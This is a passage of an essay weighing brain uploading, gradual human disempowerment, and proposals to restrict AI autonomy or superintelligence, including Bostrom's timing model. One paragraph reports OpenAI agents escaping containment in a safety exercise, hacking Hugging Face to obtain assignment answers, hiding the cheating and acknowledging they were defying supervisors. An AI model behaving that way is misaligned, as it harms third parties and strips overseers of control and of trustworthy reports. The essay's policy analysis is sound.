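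Though crude, the brain model is still impressive. It gives every neuron the same properties and sets the strength of all the connections with a single number that researchers found by trial and error, yet it reproduces parts of feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of a fly's behaviour. But Mineault notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. To be of any use to a person, an upload would have to preserve what they had learned as well as their reflexes.

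Lifelike behaviour can also be misleading. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) reports a deliberately absurd experiment in which researchers attached the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the virtual body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly.

If a company combined a poor emulation of a person's brain with a language model trained on that person's messages, the result might convince the family while containing almost nothing of the original mind. Carboncopies wants researchers to agree on definitions and tests of success before anyone announces another upload.

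*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, which Google and the research centre HHMI Janelia published in September 2026. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). The nerve cord carries signals between brain and body, so its map could replace some of the shortcuts in Eon's model. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing video games. The creator of one video admitted that the fly had been overtrained on a single music track, and Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

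Nobody has emulated a mouse's brain either. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, a research centre, describes a simulation of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation can't be a copy of a particular mouse's mind, because no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex.

### What autonomous AI would add

AI is already used as a tool in uploading research. Software traces millions of neuron branches through images of brain tissue without needing approval for each step, and people correct the result. Better software could remove most of that correction work without being able to act on anything beyond the image files.

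AI agents could contribute more by doing the research themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Ten thousand capable agents would greatly expand that workforce, and they could design microscopes, improve the tracing software and plan experiments. Scientists could still approve each experiment on a living animal without slowing the work much. Because the field is so small, governments could also speed it up considerably just by hiring more people.

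Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would soon solve the remaining problems is a forecast about its capability. In the same paper, he says that a general superintelligence would be able to make its own plans, and so may be better described as an autonomous agent than as a tool. But this ability doesn't imply that it would have to act independently. A superintelligence that only answered questions might discover how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Scientists could then test the method on a fly by comparing its predictions with recordings from neurons that the AI had never seen.

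A machine that scans a human brain by slicing and photographing it would need some autonomy, because no one could approve every cut, but it wouldn't need to choose its own goals. Sandberg and Bostrom expect slices about 50 nanometres thick, so a brain 15 centimetres long would produce about three million of them.

The decision to begin does need a person's approval, because this kind of scanning destroys the brain, and an AI that did it without permission would be killing someone. Reliable preservation would also make the decision less urgent, since people who died before uploading was ready could be preserved until it was. That would weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence for the sake of people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines that case.

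### Whether the upload would be the same person

Suppose a clinic scans a dying woman's brain, then starts a program that has her memories and says that it is her. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish whether such a program behaves like her, whether it is conscious, and whether it is a continuation of her. Her friends could test the first by talking to it, but conversation could not settle the other two.

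The case for conscious uploads, as the philosopher Russell Blackford states it in *Would you upload yourself?*, is that if minds are essentially what happens when brains carry out certain computations, powerful computers should be able to duplicate them. David Chalmers defends a similar view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so his behaviour never changes. If the chips can't support consciousness, his experience must either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, or fade while he sincerely insists that everything looks as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that the man probably stays conscious.

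This argument is good, but it isn't a proof, because the chips would make the man say he felt fine whether or not he did. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks that consciousness may depend on biology. He compares it to photosynthesis, since a computer can simulate every reaction in a leaf without making any sugar. The comparison works if a mind is more like sugar than like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a sum really does the sum.

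Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. If the scanner left that person unharmed, there would be two people, and the original would probably not agree to die just because the upload had the same memories. It seems odd that the upload would become the original merely because the scanner killed the original. People who hold that a copy is never the original conclude that destructive uploading kills one person and creates another who is very similar.

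In *Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers is more hopeful about gradual replacement. If doctors replaced 1% of a patient's brain each month, the patient would presumably survive the first month, and the second, and so on. After 100 months, the whole brain would be artificial, with no obvious point at which the patient had died. A critic can reply that small changes add up, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. Gradual replacement also needs technology that is much further away than slicing and scanning.

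Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry too much about whether a future person would strictly be them, and that what matters is the continuation of their memories, intentions and character. He imagined a surgeon who moves each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two different people. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived, and Parfit asked why the survival of both halves should be any worse. On this view, an accurate upload could be about as good as ordinary survival.

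Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes uploading, treats it as a bet. Suppose an upload would last 1,000 years, and a woman thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving the procedure as a conscious person. Uploading then gives her 800 expected years. If medicine could keep her body healthy for 900 years, she should refuse. If she has a year to live, even a 1% chance of success gives her ten expected years. Agar's argument relies on his expectation that medicine will be very good by the time uploading is possible, so it is weakest for people who are dying.

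A superintelligence might find better arguments about personal identity, but it could present them as advice. If Parfit is right, there may be no further fact for it to discover, and each person would have to decide what kind of survival they care about.

### Hanson's society of copied workers

Uploading could transform the economy even if it saved no lives. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explores this in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls an emulated person an "em" and assumes ems arrive before AI can match people at most jobs.

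Once a company has trained one em, it can make copies for little more than the cost of the hardware. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em lawyer, and clients pay $20. Companies can profit by adding more copies until competition pushes the price close to $1. Hanson therefore expects wages to drop to about what it costs to keep an em running. Ordinary people couldn't compete for most jobs and would have to live on investments, pensions or charity.

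Hanson expects companies to copy only the most productive people, so most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand humans. A typical em might think 1,000 times as fast as a person and experience a year in under nine hours. The economy might double every month or so, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Many ems would exist for only a few hours, to finish a task. Ending such a copy could be a death or more like forgetting an afternoon, depending on which side of the dispute about identity is right.

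Hanson's forecast is very different from the promise of an end to death, because a few people would have millions of successors while most would have none unless they could pay for their own hardware. The forecast also assumes that brain emulations arrive before other advanced AI, which looks doubtful because AI agents already do long programming jobs and no one has emulated a fly's brain.

### Emulated people in place of autonomous AI

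Some people would still prefer emulated humans to autonomous AI as the most powerful actors. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon says it wants brain emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." An emulated human would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give an AI reliably. Arbital's example of 50 uploaded alignment researchers relies on the same hope.

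Ems could also weaken the argument that human approval is too slow. A review that takes a person ten minutes would take an em 0.6 seconds at 1,000 times normal speed. An AI agent could then wait for approval at every step of most jobs without much delay. But the reviewer would experience each outside hour as about six weeks of checking an AI's work, and would need rest, company and a reason to continue.

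An uploaded mind with power of its own would pose many of the same dangers as autonomous AI. It would have goals that other people couldn't readily change, and it might copy itself and think far faster than any government could respond. It could also inherit human ambition and cruelty as well as kindness. A company that owned the hardware could delete the copies that objected to its orders and keep the ones that obeyed.

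A project to emulate people also risks creating a brain-like AI with no particular person's values before it manages to copy anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom expect partial results to be useful for building AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task". If speeding up emulation requires a superintelligence, emulated people would arrive too late to replace that superintelligence, though they might help supervise it.

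## Whether people should want benefits delivered autonomously

Even if AI could cure most diseases, make goods cheap and upload minds, people might have reasons not to want these benefits from systems that act on their own. One political reason is that governments and companies listen to people partly because they need people's work, and they would need it much less if AI did nearly everything.

### Losing influence without a takeover

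*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebellion or sudden jump in capability. In its account, people keep the economy and the state working in their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and companies have to make things that people with wages want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

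Both would weaken if AI replaced most workers. A strike achieves little if the employer can run more copies of an AI, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might try to protect their position through politics, but those companies could use their growing profits to change laws and public opinion. Young people who expected AI to take over a profession would stop training for it, which would leave employers even more dependent on AI.

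People might not notice the loss at first because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows 20-fold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 10%. They would be twice as rich as before, but nine tenths of the economy would serve ends other than theirs. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. If competition from AI raised the price of land and energy fivefold, the same people could afford only 40% as much of either as before.

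This is a forecast, and there is no close historical test of it. Norway stayed a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy, and its government still needed its citizens' work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If people continue to do some essential tasks for decades, which Jones and Tonetti think is possible, they will keep much of their bargaining power.

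Requiring people to approve AI's actions would not solve the problem by itself. If one person supervised 1,000 agents, employers would need the supervisors but not the other workers. An AI that only gave advice would have the same effect if it let ten people do the work of a thousand. The argument is therefore mainly against replacing people, and it supports building AI that makes nurses and builders more productive rather than AI that does their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

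### What people would have left to do

A person who kept their vote and their income might still feel that nothing they did mattered. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an experience machine that could make someone believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one already knows.

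Nozick's "result machine" is a closer comparison for a cure discovered by AI than his experience machine, because the cure would be real. The result machine produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced, and it disturbed Nozick that such a machine would live people's lives for them. But for a patient with malaria, the result is what matters. The loss that worried Nozick would fall mostly on people who wanted to find the cure themselves.

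John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks work is bad for many of the people who do it. He worries more about automation outside work. An achievement requires a person's own effort to bring about the result, so if AI answers the great scientific questions and solves the great social problems, people can no longer achieve those things. They could try to keep up by merging with machines, which Danaher calls a "cyborg utopia". He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games, art and other pursuits that are worthwhile even if they solve no problem in the wider world.

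Chess gives Danaher some support, since people still play it seriously even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But a chess player wants to beat another person, while a medical researcher wants patients to recover, so a game can be as difficult as research without being as important.

Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world where technology has removed the practical reasons even for most leisure activities. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to go shopping if an AI knows their taste better than they do. Bostrom argues that people could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Traditions and relationships would supply other purposes. A man who promised his grandmother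 he would tend her garden himself can't keep the promise by sending a robot.

These answers make a fairly convincing case that life could be good in such a world, but they don't restore the kind of achievement Danaher describes. Keeping AI in an advisory role wouldn't restore it either. If an oracle could answer every scientific question, a scientist who carried out its instructions would have achieved little more than one who watched a robot do it. A hiker can ignore a cable car and walk up the mountain without harming anyone, but a researcher who ignored a known cure for the satisfaction of finding it would be letting patients die. Preserving people's sense of purpose is therefore a good reason to leave some activities to them, but a weak reason to forgo medicine.

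### Who chooses for everyone else

A few companies are now making the decision. Writing in Asia Times, a scientist who signed a call to stop research on superintelligence describes superintelligence as a goal set by "a privileged few". Human control of AI doesn't remove this objection, since the humans in control might be the same few. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers.

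In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, asks "what kind of AI does the world really want?" and suggests that this may be the most important question of our time. His company's answer is "humanist superintelligence", which he defines as advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. That is a real concession if the company keeps to it when rivals don't. But the definition states an aim without a method, and Microsoft itself answered the question of what the world wants.

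In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults what role, if any, AI should play in various tasks. About two thirds wanted it to have at least a small role in developing new medicines, and nearly three quarters wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. This suggests that people object to AI much more in some areas of life than in others. But a "role" could mean giving advice or making decisions, so the answers don't show how much autonomy people would accept in medicine.

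The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reports that 64% felt superhuman AI should not be developed until someone has proved it safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and few people would endorse anything described as unregulated. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the 95% must include anyone who was unsure or who wanted fast development with some rules. The 64% figure is better evidence, though people might answer differently if the question mentioned patients who could die while waiting for the proof.

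### Limits on autonomy and limits on capability

Some critics want to restrict autonomy directly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as they give an agent more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

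The definition is useful because it allows for systems with a fixed job, such as driverless cars and insulin pumps. But the claim that risk always rises with autonomy is too strong. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human approval did, so replacing human approval with the check would have made people safer. Mitchell and colleagues are more convincing about agents with no preset limits, because an automatic check is itself a preset limit.

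The best-known proposal restricts capability instead. The Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. According to the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, nearly 65,000 people signed, including Bengio and eight Nobel laureates. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Many signatories say that narrower tools could deliver the medical benefits. One of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, objects to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control," but the ban would also cover a superhuman oracle.

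Unlike most safety proposals, the statement requires public support. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, its developers would need the public's agreement before building it. The signatories don't say how anyone would measure that agreement, or whose public would count. Aguirre, another leader of the institute, told Hardin, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

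In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes Sanders's worry that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement mentioned an attack by more than a thousand OpenAI agents. The agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

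Sanders worries about autonomy, but the bill mainly restricts capability. According to Fortune, it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. A system could have both abilities and still do nothing without a person's approval, so neither is autonomy. The nearest thing to autonomy in the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's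 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is "subverting shutdown commands", one example of a capability that the new agency would require to be removed.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | A superhuman oracle | A weaker agent with no preset limits on its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Agents that write and run code beyond preset limits | Allowed | Banned |
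| Statement on Superintelligence | AI better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | Banned until both conditions hold | Allowed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and AI with any precursor trait | Banned permanently | Banned if it has a precursor trait |

Mitchell and colleagues' approach has a weakness, which is that an AI adviser is easy to turn into an agent. Restricting capability avoids this problem but gives up more of the benefits. Reason notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, and concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have now. If so, people would also lose those models' help with mathematics and medicine. The bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement,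 meaning AI that designs better AI.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest reply to all these objections is that people are dying now. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million more deaths.

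His basic model counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine reduces everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of catastrophe, launching superintelligence immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it if

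(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The 1,400-year figure does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The best time to wait, in years, is then

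t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r ≈ 0.105. The best wait is about eight months. If the chance starts at 50%, it is 9.4 years. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of the population, so it is worthwhile only while safety work removes enough risk to make up for those deaths.

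Long waits are best only when the danger is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, the danger soon passes, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. Bostrom then adds further assumptions to the 50% case. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait to 11.3 years, but the wait falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It rises to 8.4 years if, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Launching then would still carry about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

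A more detailed version assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. Across the eight such scenarios Bostrom tries, the best pause before full deployment ranges from none to about 16 months when the initial risk is 20%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

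The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects this. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more limited than that suggests. He says that they don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he wrote in a comment on the paper that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Still, the paper's main inputs are guesses, because nobody knows the chance of catastrophe or how quickly safety work reduces it.

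### Years gained and risks taken

In Bostrom's model, people either launch superintelligence or don't, so the model doesn't directly address autonomy. But we can use the same assumptions to compare an autonomous system with a supervised one that delivers the same medicine later. This example measures the value of safety in years of life, rather than in years of GDP as Sytsma's RAND estimate did.

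In the table below, the autonomous system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the supervised one 5%. In the last row, people wait 20 years for a system with a 1% risk. The fourth column counts only the eight billion people alive today. The final column adds 100 billion future people who would each live 1,400 years if humanity survives, and divides the total by eight billion.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Delay | Expected years per living person | Including future people |
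|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | 10% | None | 1,260 | 17,010 |
| Supervised system | 5% | 1 year | 1,298 | 17,923 |
| Supervised system | 5% | 3 years | 1,237 | 17,862 |
| Much safer system | 1% | 20 years | 856 | 18,181 |

For people alive today, supervision is worth a delay of one year but not three. With a three-year delay, supervision would have to cut the risk from 10% to about 3% to be worthwhile. With a five-year delay, even a perfectly safe system would be worse than the autonomous one, because nearly 12% of people would die while waiting. This is a serious argument against slow supervision, but a much weaker one against milestone reviews, which might add only weeks or months.

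Counting future people reverses the order and moves the 20-year wait from worst to best, because a catastrophe would prevent all those lives, while a delay mainly harms people alive now. The wait becomes better than an immediate launch once about 26 billion future people are counted, roughly 200 years of births at today's rate. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born will reject this step, and calculation can't settle that disagreement.

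The answer also changes if tools deliver part of the gain first. Suppose narrower AI soon helped doctors halve the death rate, so that people had 80 years left on average instead of 40. With m₀ = 1/80 and the same 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 6.6 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 10% instead of nearly 19%. Better medicine would save lives directly and also make waiting for safer superintelligence less harmful.

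Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify much longer delays, even before the treatments arrive, if people expected them soon. But he doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials. In his more detailed model, lower death rates lengthen the best pause only moderately, partly because safety progress soon slows. Trials would delay a superintelligence's treatments too, but in his basic calculation, a ten-year wait after launch would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 96%.

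A pause could also fail to improve safety. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, that a military exemption might encourage destructive uses, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended. A leading company could avoid many of these problems by choosing to pause only until its rivals caught up, but he thinks any such lead is only a few months.

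Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. But a patient can refuse surgery, while whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf. He notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Developers may have different interests from either group. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept a higher one. A public vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to developers, although a healthy majority could still vote for a delay that dying people would not survive.
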